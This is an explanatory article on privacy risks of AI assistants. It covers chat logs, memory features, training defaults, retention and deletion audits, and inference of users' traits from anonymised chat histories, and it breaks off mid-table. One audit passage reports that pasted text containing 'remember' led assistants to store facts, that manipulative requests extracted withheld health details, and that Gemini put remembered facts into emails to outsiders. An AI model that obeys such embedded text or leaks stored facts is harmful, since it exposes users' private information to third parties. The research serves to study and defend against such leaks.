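# Privacy risks of centralised AI platforms that hold personal data and behavioural profiles

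## What a centralised learning platform is and why its knowledge of people causes concern

On a centralised platform, one company, the operator, collects, stores and processes the data of many users on machines it controls. Search engines and social networks work this way, as do the AI assistants that people now consult about their work, health and families, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It is a learning platform if the operator uses what people type to improve it, whether by training later models on the conversations or by keeping notes to tailor future answers to a particular person. Privacy scholars and regulators worry about what the operator learns about people. A person may tell an assistant a combination of things that they would not tell any one doctor, lawyer or friend. The operator may then be able to read them, as may anyone who can force it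 to hand them over or break into its systems.

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026), up from 700 million in the summer of 2025. The current figure probably overstates the number of people. According to a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 study, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (December 2026), the company counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts, or two devices and no account, counted twice. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the duplicates, and OpenAI may have changed its method since. Even if a third of the count were duplicates, 800 million people would remain.

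### Personal data, inferences and profiles

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Even without a name, an identification number, a location or an online identifier is enough if it identifies somebody directly or indirectly. The definition also covers people who do not use the service, so anyone who complains to an assistant about a named landlord has supplied personal data about the landlord.

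Inference means working out something that a person did not state from what they did say or do. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the company does not ask ChatGPT users for their gender, so it estimates the gender balance for its usage statistics from typically masculine or feminine first names. By this method, the share of feminine names among those it could classify rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Misclassifying someone with an ambiguous name such as Robin does little harm in a statistic about millions of people. If a company made the same guess about a single account and kept it, the mistake would become part of that person's profile and might continue to affect them.

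A profile is a set of stated and inferred facts about one person, used to predict or influence what that person does. It does not necessarily separate the stated facts from the guesses. The European regulation defines the related term "profiling" as automated processing that evaluates people, for instance by predicting their health, finances, interests or movements.

### One user and three kinds of record

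A woman might use the same assistant for a year. In February she asks whether she can drink wine while taking sertraline, an antidepressant. In May she pastes in a letter from her landlord and asks whether the rent increase is legal. In September she asks what will happen to the tenancy if she and her husband divorce. Her words can end up in a conversation log, a memory and a trained model's weights, which all behave differently.

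The conversation log stores what she and the assistant wrote, along with details such as the time, device and account. It includes the landlord's letter word for word.

A memory is a note or past conversation that the assistant consults in later sessions. From these three chats, the assistant might store the facts that she takes an antidepressant, rents her flat and is separating from her husband. ChatGPT can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* (October 2026). OpenAI stores saved memories separately from the chat history, so deleting the February chat does not automatically delete a saved memory made from it. To remove a fact, she has to delete the chat, the saved memory and any copy of the fact in her files or connected apps. She can read a summary of what the assistant has stored about her, but it may not include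 everything the assistant can use.

The weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces and that the software uses to compute each next word of a reply. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes how the model predicts a missing word, the training process adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction, and this repeats across millions of sentences. Chatting with the model does not change the weights. In 2024 the programmer Simon Willison quoted an Anthropic engineer as saying that Claude runs on tens of thousands of identical servers, which all load the same unchanging file. So what the woman types in February does not alter the model that answers her neighbour in March.

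Her words can still reach a later model if the operator trains it on her conversations. OpenAI may train on both chats and memories from personal accounts while the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. The company says that models keep no copies of the data they learn from. But it also removes duplicates from its training data to reduce the risk that a model repeats it. This suggests that models can repeat training data, which researchers call memorisation.

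An operator can find and delete a person's log or memory, but the model's weights have no entry under that person's name. OpenAI says that it uses training data to develop a model's abilities and not to build profiles of individuals. That may well be true, but the statement doesn't cover logs or memories. A memory that records a person's medicine, tenancy and marriage is already a profile in the ordinary sense, even if its only purpose is to give that person better answers.

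### Four things an operator can centralise

The word "centralised" can refer to at least four things. Collection is gathering data from people. Storage is where the records are kept. Computation is where the processing happens, including training and running models. Control is the power to decide what the data are for, who may see them and when to erase them. An engineer or a legislator can change one of these without changing the others.

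On a mainstream assistant, all four belong to one company. OpenAI, for example, keeps conversation content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and around the world, but decisions about these machines remain centralised.

Other arrangements centralise some layers but not others. When a phone runs a small model by itself, storage and computation stay with the phone's owner, but the company that supplies the model still decides what it will do. In federated learning, phones train a shared model together and send a server their updates to the model instead of their raw data. The company never pools the records, but it still designs the training and usually owns the resulting model. A group of hospitals could instead store all its records on one machine but share control by requiring every member's agreement before anyone uses them. A company that calls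 its product decentralised therefore tells users little unless it says which layer it means.

### From the National Data Center to surveillance capitalism

An early and very public dispute over a computerised store of personal data concerned a plan of this mixed kind. In April 1965 a committee of American social scientists, led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles, recommended that the federal government set up a national data center. Kraus (2013), in *Statistical Dèjá Vu*, reconstructs what followed. Twenty statistical agencies held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers had trouble even finding out what existed. The centre would obtain the agencies' tapes, preserve them and supply scholars with results. Edgar Dunn, a consultant who reviewed the idea for the Bureau of the Budget, thought that assembling the files mattered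 less than being able to match records across them. A task force under Carl Kaysen endorsed the plan in October 1966, largely for its efficiency, since people and businesses would fill in fewer forms and the government would spend less on processing and storage. The official behind the plan had told the task force that the centre should not collect anything from the public itself, so collection would stay dispersed while storage and much of the computation were centralised.

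Congress was already alarmed. At hearings in June and July 1966, Dunn played down privacy concerns, and the plan's supporters could not explain how their centre would differ from a system for compiling dossiers. *Time* magazine said opponents saw the proposal as a "computerized fact vampire". Cornelius Gallagher, the New Jersey congressman who chaired the House hearings, acknowledged that the officials did not intend to build dossiers, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". He expected growing pressure to add more information about individuals, including tax, credit, health and school records, and even police files. The writer Vance Packard suspected that an American Big Brother would be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency". In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until its planners had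 fully explored the technical requirements for protecting privacy. The government never built it, and the wider alarm about records and computers led to the Privacy Act of 1974.

Kraus, who worked at the Census Bureau, concludes that researchers and agencies must think through the practical implications of such plans and explain them clearly to the public. A clear explanation would not have satisfied Gallagher, who understood the centre's purpose but objected to how it might be used later. Stopping the centre also did less for privacy than the headlines suggested. A Senate survey of the period found more than three billion records on individuals already in federal files, some of them under confidentiality rules that the agencies did not enforce. Congress had blocked the plan to store data together, but agencies kept collecting it, and better techniques later made it easier to link data sets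 without a single archive.

Holt's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State* shows that in the 1960s people feared surveillance by the state. By the 2000s, companies were building files on people that held kinds of information the Bureau of the Budget had never asked for. Search engines recorded what people looked up, and social networks recorded their friends, their tastes and how long they looked at a photograph. People handed over this information while using free services funded by advertisers.

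Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, gave this business its best-known name in her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. In her account, a search company first records clicks to learn which results were useful. It then finds that the records contain more than it needs to run the service, an excess Zuboff calls behavioural surplus. The company uses this surplus to predict what people will do and sells the predictions to other businesses. Better predictions sell for more, so the company has a reason to record more of people's lives and eventually to steer their behaviour, which makes it easier to predict.

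This argument is about incentives, so it applies to AI assistants only to the extent that their operators make money from prediction. An operator that sells subscriptions has much less reason to collect surplus data than one that sells advertising. ChatGPT has had both sources of revenue since early 2026, when OpenAI began showing advertisements there.

### What conversation adds

A search engine mostly receives fragments. The woman in the example might have typed "sertraline alcohol" into a search box, and the search company would have had to guess whether she was a patient, a nurse or a student. She may tell an assistant that she started the tablets when her husband moved out, drinks most evenings and has not told her doctor. People explain themselves to these systems in full sentences, with reasons, dates and other people's names, so profilers can read much of what they once had to infer.

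The system also replies, so it can ask how much she drinks, and a helpful answer gives her a reason to tell it more next time. If it has a memory, the same software that stores details about her life also writes the advice she reads. A search engine's operator also had some influence over her through the links it listed, but those links did not address her personally or answer her objections.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a sample of conversations from the consumer version and found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% of the total to more than 70%. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, divides messages by purpose: 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked for a piece of work such as a draft or a plan, and 11% did neither and were usually reflection or play. The 11% figure suggests that most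 people don't use the chatbot mainly to confide in it. But a message's purpose is a poor guide to how much it reveals about the sender, since the question about sertraline and wine would count as a request for information or advice.

The researchers used automated tools to sort 1.5 million conversations without reading the messages, which kept the users' words from curious staff. Such tools also let an operator sort conversations by subject on that scale without paying anyone to read them. The officials of 1966 had no such tool for free text.

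### Contextual integrity

Defining privacy as secrecy or as control over one's information does not clearly explain how this would wrong the woman, since she gave up secrecy when she pressed "send" and exercised control by choosing to type. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) offers another account, which she calls contextual integrity. Every social setting, she argues, has norms about what information it is appropriate to ask for and reveal, and to whom the listener may pass it on. In her account, a flow of information respects privacy when it obeys the norms of its setting and violates it otherwise.

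Judging a case therefore requires knowing the setting, who sends and receives the information, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it moves. Nissenbaum (2007) finds such norms most concrete in the confidentiality rules of law and medicine. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) writes that people care most that information "flows appropriately", and she denies that the right to privacy is a right to control information or to keep others from it.

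The woman's three questions belong to three settings. A doctor may ask about her drinking and tell a specialist, but may not tell her landlord. A housing adviser needs to see her lease but not her prescription. A divorce lawyer hears things that must not reach the other side. The assistant receives all three questions through one account, under one privacy policy, and its memory can carry a fact from one setting into another. She might welcome that if it made the advice about her divorce more considerate, but not if the sertraline came up in a custody dispute. The norms of the doctor's surgery would then not have protected her, even if the operator had followed its policy in full.

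Contextual integrity also helps explain the resistance to the National Data Center, which was to hold only data that government offices already had. Citizens had reported their income for tax and answered the census to be counted. Matching the two sets of records would have created a new flow of information, even if no one collected any new facts.

The theory is harder to apply in new settings, where norms are less settled. Doctors and patients have had a very long time to settle who may know what. ChatGPT is four years old, and people disagree on whether an assistant is more like a doctor, a search box or a diary, each of which would bring different norms. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) rejects the argument that an operator's privacy policy supplies the norms once users accept it. Such consent assumes that people can understand every relevant fact when they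 agree. The woman who asked about wine in February, for example, could not have known that by September a lawyer might want to read the answer. Nissenbaum holds that clearer policies will not solve this problem. She wants substantive norms for each setting that limit what a service may collect, with whom it may share the data and under what conditions.

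## How conversations become stored records and personal profiles

When the woman asks ChatGPT in February whether she can drink wine while taking sertraline, OpenAI keeps her question until she deletes it. Before then, software may score the question, a staff member may read it, and the memory system may turn it into a note about her, with different rules applying to each of these copies.

Most of what outsiders know about how AI platforms store conversations and build profiles comes from the operators' own documents. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies, help pages and settings screens of five consumer services in February 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot. Such a comparison can show what a company reserves the right to do, but not how often it does it.

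### The log, the classifier and the reviewer

The first record is the conversation log, which holds the text, time, device and account, and may also hold uploaded files, the user's internet address and a rough location. If the user speaks instead of typing, OpenAI also keeps the audio for as long as the chat stays in their history. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a regular chat on a personal account is kept until the user deletes it, even if it is archived.

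Operators also run classifiers, programs that score a conversation for signs of abuse or danger. Christakis reports that Anthropic uses specially trained versions of Claude to monitor conversations as they happen, and separately condenses an account's chats into summaries. The summaries let staff notice patterns that no single chat would reveal, such as an automated propaganda campaign.

A classifier's score is a record about the user, and it can show that a conversation was flagged even after the conversation is deleted. In February 2026 Anthropic kept flagged conversations for up to two years and their scores for up to seven. One reason to keep old scores is that they help staff notice when a classifier starts flagging conversations more or less often.

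All five operators reserve the right to let people read conversations, for reasons such as safety, security or improving the product. Google warns Gemini users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Google and Anthropic detach a chat from the user's account before review and use filters to remove identifying details. These steps work less well for the landlord's letter that the woman pasted in May than for a question about a recipe, because a filter may remove her name but leave the street, the rent and the date she moved in.

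Operators say they review only a limited subset of chats, but they rarely specify what causes a chat to be selected, and users typically cannot find out whether anyone has read theirs. Christakis proposes that operators notify users of a review where feasible, or at least give them a log of who has had access. Either measure would let the woman know that a reviewer had read the sertraline question, but would not prevent the reviewer from reading it.

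### Training and retention at five operators

The table gives the position that Christakis found as of 23 February 2026, for ordinary consumer accounts. Business accounts usually have different terms.

| Service | Training on chats | What opting out costs | How long data stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | Nothing stated; history remains | Temporary chats up to about 30 days; no separate period given for reviewed chats |
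| Gemini | Generally on while "Keep Activity" is on | Saved chat history | Up to 72 hours with activity off; reviewed chats up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity |
| Claude | On by default since September 2025 | No features, but see retention | Back-end copies up to five years with training on, 30 days with it off; flagged chats up to two years |
| Grok | On by default | Nothing stated | Deleted and private chats about 30 days, with exceptions; no separate period given for reviewed chats |
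| DeepSeek | Policy permits it; default unclear | Unclear | No clear period for reviewed chats |

OpenAI's current help pages still match the ChatGPT row. The other rows show the rules as of February, and operators do revise them. Anthropic, for example, reversed its default on training in September 2025. Until then, it did not train on consumer chats unless the user had sent feedback, which was a selling point with people who cared about privacy.

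Christakis concludes that every major provider now trains on consumer chats by default. This conclusion is well supported for four of the five providers. DeepSeek's documents allow training and mention a right to opt out, but they do not clearly state whether training is on by default or where to find the opt-out setting.

Opting out also applies only to future training and cannot reliably remove the influence of a chat that has already gone into a model. Most operators keep the right to use conversations for safety work, and Anthropic may still use flagged chats to improve its safety models. At OpenAI and xAI, a user who has opted out can undo that choice for an entire conversation, perhaps without realising it, by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on one reply.

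Some operators tie the training choice to something else the user wants. In Gemini, one switch controls both saved history and training, so people who want to return to earlier chats have a reason to leave it on. At Anthropic, the choice affects how long the company keeps back-end copies, although deleting a conversation overrides the five-year retention period. On the social network X, the terms of January 2026 give the company a licence to use Grok prompts and replies "for any purpose", and Christakis thinks this appears to undercut the opt-out in the settings.

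The wording of a setting may matter too. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford, whose 2025 study Christakis cites, object to OpenAI's label "Improve the model for everyone". They argue it appeals to users' guilt instead of explaining what the company will do with their data.

ChatGPT has a temporary mode that can be used for a single sensitive question. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, these chats stay out of the user's history and aren't used for training unless the user saves them, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. A temporary chat can still use existing memories. If the woman opens one to ask about her divorce, the answer may take her sertraline into account unless she chooses "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message.

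### How a memory reaches a later conversation

Chatting does not change the model's weights, so a fact that a user mentions in February can affect an answer in June only if software, such as a memory system, adds it to the text the model reads then. ChatGPT's memory system has gone through several versions, and the differences between them affect how much readers can rely on studies of it.

The first version, from April 2024, kept a list of saved memories. During a chat, the model could call a tool named "bio" and send it a sentence such as "User takes sertraline", which the tool stored with the account. Later conversations started with the stored sentences as background. If the woman asked in June for a birthday menu, the model would receive the note along with her request and might leave out the wine.

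OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes what the company thought was wrong with this list. The tool wrote only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, so it missed a great deal. Its notes also became outdated, so a user who had mentioned being in Singapore might get tips for restaurants in Singapore long after flying home.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes an account of the user. In June 2026 it began replacing the list with a much-expanded version of this process. The new system can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense once July is over. It draws on many conversations at once, so a note may not come from any single message.

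The operator's argument for storing this information is that it makes the assistant more useful. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks what to buy for an underwater photography setup. ChatGPT gives a long checklist of things that might fit when it has no memory of the user, but with memory it identifies the user's camera and recommends a compatible part. People who use an assistant for a long illness or a complicated tenancy dispute would gain at least as much from not having to explain everything again. However, since ChatGPT introduced advertising, the same memories can help select the ads.

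Other assistants work similarly. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) distinguishes persistent memory, where the system stores facts in a dedicated place, from chat history, where it looks things up in old conversations. Many assistants use both by default. The companies do not publish the details, so outsiders have to infer them from exported files or the assistants' behaviour.

### Who starts the notes and what they contain

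Two studies use saved ChatGPT memories from people who downloaded their own data and donated the files to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines files from 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, recruited through the research website Prolific. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in total. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) covers 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

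To find out whether the user or ChatGPT had started each note, both groups searched the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember" or "note that". Dash and colleagues found such a phrase in 4% of cases and attributed the other 96% to ChatGPT. Zaman and Hoque searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for typing errors, and found one in just under 5% of cases. This method will miss some requests, such as "from now on, call me Sam". But missed requests would have to be very common to change the conclusion that ChatGPT started most of the notes, and the two studies found almost the same figure in quite different groups of users.

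OpenAI has described the feature inconsistently. In its page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, saved memories are details that "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". But according to another OpenAI page, which Dash and colleagues quote, ChatGPT could save useful details "without you needing to ask". The donated files fit the second description. Users may still welcome some notes they didn't request, such as a record of a nut allergy they mentioned while planning dinner and would otherwise have to mention again.

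Dash and colleagues then used an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to label the contents of the notes. It labelled 28% of them as containing personal data, as the European regulation defines it, and 7% as containing data from the regulation's specially protected categories, mostly health. The specially protected data appeared in the notes of 54% of the participants. OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT not to record sensitive information unless the user asked.

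The 28% is uncertain because the model's labels matched the human checkers' only 74% of the time. The regulation's definition is also so broad that nearly any note stored under someone's account would qualify. The figure is probably best read as the share of notes that contain something recognisably personal, such as a name or a job.

More than half of the notes (52%) recorded something psychological. The researchers borrowed seven categories from work on how people understand one another's minds, including emotions, desires, beliefs and knowledge. One example note recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user had not known what a Gantt chart was. Both count towards the 52%, so the figure does not mean that half of the notes were intimate. Desires, which include any preference or goal, were by far the most common category, appearing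 in 73% of the psychological notes. This is roughly what one would expect from a system meant to help people get things done, but a record of users' desires is also a good start on a profile for anyone who wants to influence them.

Zaman and Hoque focused on health and reported that 41% of memory updates contained a health disclosure. This is an overstatement, because 62% of those disclosures were an age, gender or occupation, which the researchers counted as context for a medical question. Symptoms and stigmatised conditions such as mental illness or HIV together appeared in 260 of the 7,051 updates, or just under 4%. The labels also conflict with the same model's risk scores. The model gave 82% of the updates the lowest score, which the researchers reserved for text with no personal health data, so by that measure at most 18% could contain a health disclosure.

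They also argue that memory selectively keeps high-risk diagnoses, but their numbers don't support this very well. About 3.6% of memory updates scored as high or extreme risk, the same share as for whole conversations. Symptoms made up 16% of health disclosures in the conversations but only 4% of those in memory.

Stored notes can become outdated. For example, if a person asks about a cough that lasts a week, the system may store a note that the user has a persistent cough, with no end date. Similarly, an automatic note about a user's marital problems could remain after the couple reconciles.

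### How accurately the notes reflect what people said

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users had told ChatGPT. This figure measures word overlap, the share of a memory's words that also appear anywhere in the user's record. That record included earlier memories, and a long enough record will contain most common words. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%.

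In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's record. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some memories received low ratings because the supporting fact was in an uploaded file that GPT-4o did not have. Others were guesses. For example, one person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is probably right, but a similar inference from a question about antidepressants could lead ChatGPT to record a user as a patient when she was asking out of worry for a sibling.

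How people phrase a question affects what the system can attribute to them. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite questions before they reach ChatGPT, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test on about 36 questions, human checkers judged that nearly all the rewrites revealed less about the user and that roughly nine in ten still got an equally useful answer. The woman could do this by hand in February by asking whether wine is safe with sertraline, without mentioning herself, but it would be harder in September, when the advice depends on her lease and her marriage.

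### What users can see of their own profile

Donated files contain only what an operator chooses to export. To find out what else assistants retain, Jarin and colleagues invented two personas, each with about 83 personal facts, and entered those facts into free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. Many of the facts were deliberately unusual, so that an assistant could hardly guess them. This works better for a name or a rare illness than for gender, which an assistant can often guess correctly.

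In the basic version of the test, the personas mentioned their facts during ordinary tasks and never asked the assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chats but left memory on. They compared the facts shown on each assistant's memory page with the facts they could recover by asking about each one separately.

| Assistant | Facts recovered by direct questions | Facts shown on the memory page |
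|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71% | 40% |
| Gemini | 30% | 0% |
| Copilot | 35% | 0% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% |
| Replika | 48% | 39% |

On average, direct questions recovered 42% of the facts in the personas, while the pages showed 21%, or about half as many. The gap varied widely between platforms. Claude showed as many facts as the questions recovered, while Gemini and Copilot showed none.

A second version of the test used pasted text, such as a personal email, that happened to contain words like "remember". The assistants sometimes treated these words as an instruction from the user. The share of facts stored rose from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude. People often paste other people's writing into assistants, so a sentence that the user did not write, and may not have read closely, can cause an assistant to store a note.

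Jarin and colleagues also tried indirect and manipulative requests, which recovered some facts, including health details, that the assistants had withheld when asked directly. In a separate demonstration, Gemini could send email for the user, and in about 32% of attempts it put a remembered fact that nobody had mentioned in that conversation into a message to an outsider. The researchers were trying to provoke such leaks, so the rate is a poor guide to everyday use, but the result shows that an assistant able to act for a user can reveal remembered facts outside the chat.

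### What deletion removes

In the last part of the audit, Jarin and colleagues followed each company's instructions for deleting both chats and memories, waited 48 hours and questioned the assistants again. All five still revealed some deleted information. After the ordinary conversations, ChatGPT gave the correct fact in 27% of its answers to direct questions, Copilot in 24%, Replika in 13% and Claude in under 1%. Gemini revealed nothing in answer to direct questions but revealed a few facts in response to indirect requests. The facts ChatGPT still revealed included a bowel disease, drug use and an estrangement from parents.

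For ChatGPT, the comparable figure had been 35% when the researchers deleted only the chats, so deleting the memories as well made a fairly modest difference. This suggests that some of what looked like hidden memory in the earlier test may have been old chats that the assistant could still access. Copilot's results were erratic, with the 24% falling to 2% on the accounts that had received the pasted text. Slow or patchy deletion would explain that better than a policy of keeping everything.

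The companies could reasonably object that 48 hours is too soon. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from the user's view at once but allows up to 30 days to erase it from its systems. It also warns that changes to memory take time to spread, and may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Repeating the test after five or six weeks would show whether the facts eventually disappear. But keeping a backup for a month is different from continuing to use it in answers. If the woman's husband can get into her account, a deletion that takes 30 days may come too late.

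The published rules let companies keep some copies for longer. OpenAI's 30-day limit does not apply to chats it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, or to chats it must keep for security or legal reasons. Google can keep reviewed copies for three years. Deleting a chat also does not undo any training on it, even where the law gives the user a right to erasure.

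### Controls, and what has changed since the studies

Operators say that users are in control. ChatGPT users can switch memory off, correct the summary it writes about them, or tell it not to raise a subject again. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes another feature that lists the information behind a personalised answer and lets users edit or delete it. This is an improvement because users can correct stored information when it affects an answer. However, according to a guide by AI Toolbox (2026), OpenAI warns that some controls may not be available on every plan or in every region.

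Controls also help only people who know they need them. In a British study that Christakis cites, 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. Someone who believes a chat ends when they close the window has no reason to look for the memory page.

The operators have a stronger case when they point out that the systems have changed. Both studies of donated files describe the old list of saved memories, which is no longer ChatGPT's default. Jarin and colleagues tested free accounts in the weeks when OpenAI was moving users to the new system, so their ChatGPT results may mix the two. The new version may well make fewer stale or mistaken notes. However, the researchers also criticised ChatGPT for starting notes itself, which the old tool did in 95% of cases, and the new version goes further because a background process now does this by design.

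It is also harder to study. Zaman and Hoque report that, as of September 2026, ChatGPT showed users a summary by default instead of the individual entries, and that the file users could download no longer appeared to contain the entries. Both studies of donated data had depended on that file.

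## What can be inferred about a person from their records

The woman never tells ChatGPT her age, her job or where she lives, but her log contains clues to all three. The landlord's letter mentions a rent and a notice period, which vary from place to place, and the times when she types may reflect her working hours. Anyone who reads the whole log can combine such details to guess what she left out, and might work out who she is.

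OpenAI already has a user's account, so it can build a profile from guesses about her traits without having to work out her name. Working out her name matters when someone else, such as an outside researcher or a thief, gets a log that doesn't include it.

### How weak clues add up

Suppose an investigator has an unsigned log, knows that one of a town's 10,000 residents wrote it, and suspects one resident in particular, the target. Before the investigator reads the log, the odds that the target wrote it are 1 to 9,999. The log shows that its author is left-handed, takes an antidepressant, works nights and eats no meat. The target fits all four descriptions, and each description also fits one in ten of the other residents.

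Each clue is therefore ten times likelier if the target is the author than if some other resident is, so each clue multiplies the odds by ten:

(1 / 9,999) × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 / 9,999, or about 1

The odds are now about even. Counting people gives the same answer. About 1,000 of the other residents are left-handed, 100 of those take an antidepressant, ten of those also work nights, and one of those also eats no meat. The target and one other person therefore match all four clues. A fifth clue of the same strength would raise the odds to ten to one, or a probability of about 91%.

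The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that residents who share one trait with the target are no more likely than anyone else to share the next. If the fourth clue had been that the author sleeps in the daytime, nearly every night worker would have shared it, so the odds would have stayed at about one to ten. An investigator who multiplied by ten anyway would have put the probability at a half when it was about one in eleven. Many clues in a real log overlap like this because people's jobs, incomes, neighbourhoods and hobbies tend to be correlated.

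The number of candidates matters too. In a city of a million people, about 100 others would fit the same four clues, and the investigator would need six such clues for even odds of picking the right person. Guessing a trait is much easier than finding a name because there are far fewer possibilities. If a log is equally likely to belong to a man or a woman, two independent clues that are each three times as likely for a woman as for a man make the odds nine to one that it belongs to a woman.

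Computer scientists applied this reasoning to structured records long before chatbots existed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known cases. Latanya Sweeney found that a postcode, sex and date of birth together single out 87% of Americans, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched Netflix's supposedly anonymous film ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design a statistical method, but AI agents can now do similar matching from general instructions in plain English. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), researchers gave agents an imperfect record of one person's ratings and 1,000 anonymous rating histories. A strong agent could reproduce the Netflix result even when it had few ratings to compare.

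Other researchers tried to predict people's traits instead of their names. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed that Facebook likes could predict sexual orientation and political views. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues found that language models could infer location, occupation and income from what people wrote on Reddit. According to Lermen and colleagues, the models in such studies rely on signals that a skilled investigator would also recognise, and the main change is that using those signals has become much cheaper.

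### What a model can infer from a ChatGPT history

A simple way to protect someone's chats is to delete the messages in which they describe themselves. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tests how much this hides. The study collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age, gender and country. It used Llama 3.3, a language model that anyone can download, to remove messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then guessed each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

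The researchers report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's guesses that were right, and recall is the share of a group's members that it found. The model recognised about 100 of the 190 Pakistani users, a recall of 0.53. It almost never called anyone else Pakistani, so its precision was 0.98. F1 is twice the product of the two numbers divided by their sum:

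F1 = (2 × 0.98 × 0.53) / (0.98 + 0.53) = 0.69

F1 is lower than the ordinary average, which would have been 0.76, because a low score on either measure pulls F1 down more. For each trait, Zaman and Garimella then averaged the groups' scores, giving larger groups more weight.

| Trait | Always guessing the commonest group | Conventional statistical model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
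| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age (four brackets) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The result for age is weak because the language model barely beat a much simpler method. The result for country is strong, but less impressive than it looks, because many Brazilians write in Portuguese, which points to their country whatever else they delete. The paper is also inconsistent about place names. The introduction says that software removed them, but the methods section says that it only flagged them for a separate count. If the names stayed in, a question about buses in Lagos would have passed the filter, because it does not state the user's nationality.

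Most of the signal for country and gender appeared early. Among users whose country or gender the model settled on correctly, the first 5% of the median user's history was enough, or 50 messages for someone with 1,000. This was the smallest portion tested. The median was higher for women, at 20%, and for age, at 70%.

Deleting self-descriptions may hide so little because people rarely write them. Before any filtering, the model labelled 34.5% of the 1.24 million donated messages as containing personal information. That share is probably too high, because the model was instructed to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. Among the labelled messages, only about 1.5% were mainly about the user's age and 0.3% about gender. The most common subject was work and education, at 25%. If a 38-year-old woman asks for help with a performance review, the review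 may contain enough for a reader to guess her age and gender, even though she has no reason to mention them.

### Whom the model gets wrong

The model's accuracy varied widely between groups, which the average scores do not show. It correctly classified 89% of the men but classified 165 of the 360 women, nearly half, as men. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It also gave the wrong country for about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often placing them in the United States or Britain.

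Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the short explanations the model gave with its guesses and found four recurring stereotypes. The model treated technical subjects as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. For example, it placed people over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in younger age brackets. A language model's explanation doesn't always give the real cause of its answer, but these explanations fit the pattern of mistakes well.

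The stereotypes may have some statistical basis. If more men than women ask about Linux, a question about Linux is weak evidence that its author is a man. A model that gives this evidence too much weight will be wrong about most women who use Linux, but its overall score may barely fall. The donors included almost twice as many men as women, so leaning towards "man" was fairly safe on average. They also came from a crowdworking site and were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than their countries' populations, so the scores might differ considerably for a typical Nigerian or Brazilian.

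### Conversations compared with searches and videos

Search engines and video sites have gathered similar evidence about people for two decades. A group of 212 Indian donors also shared their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories, so Zaman and Garimella could repeat the test on different records of the same people. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Trait | ChatGPT | YouTube searches | Google searches | YouTube viewing |
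|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
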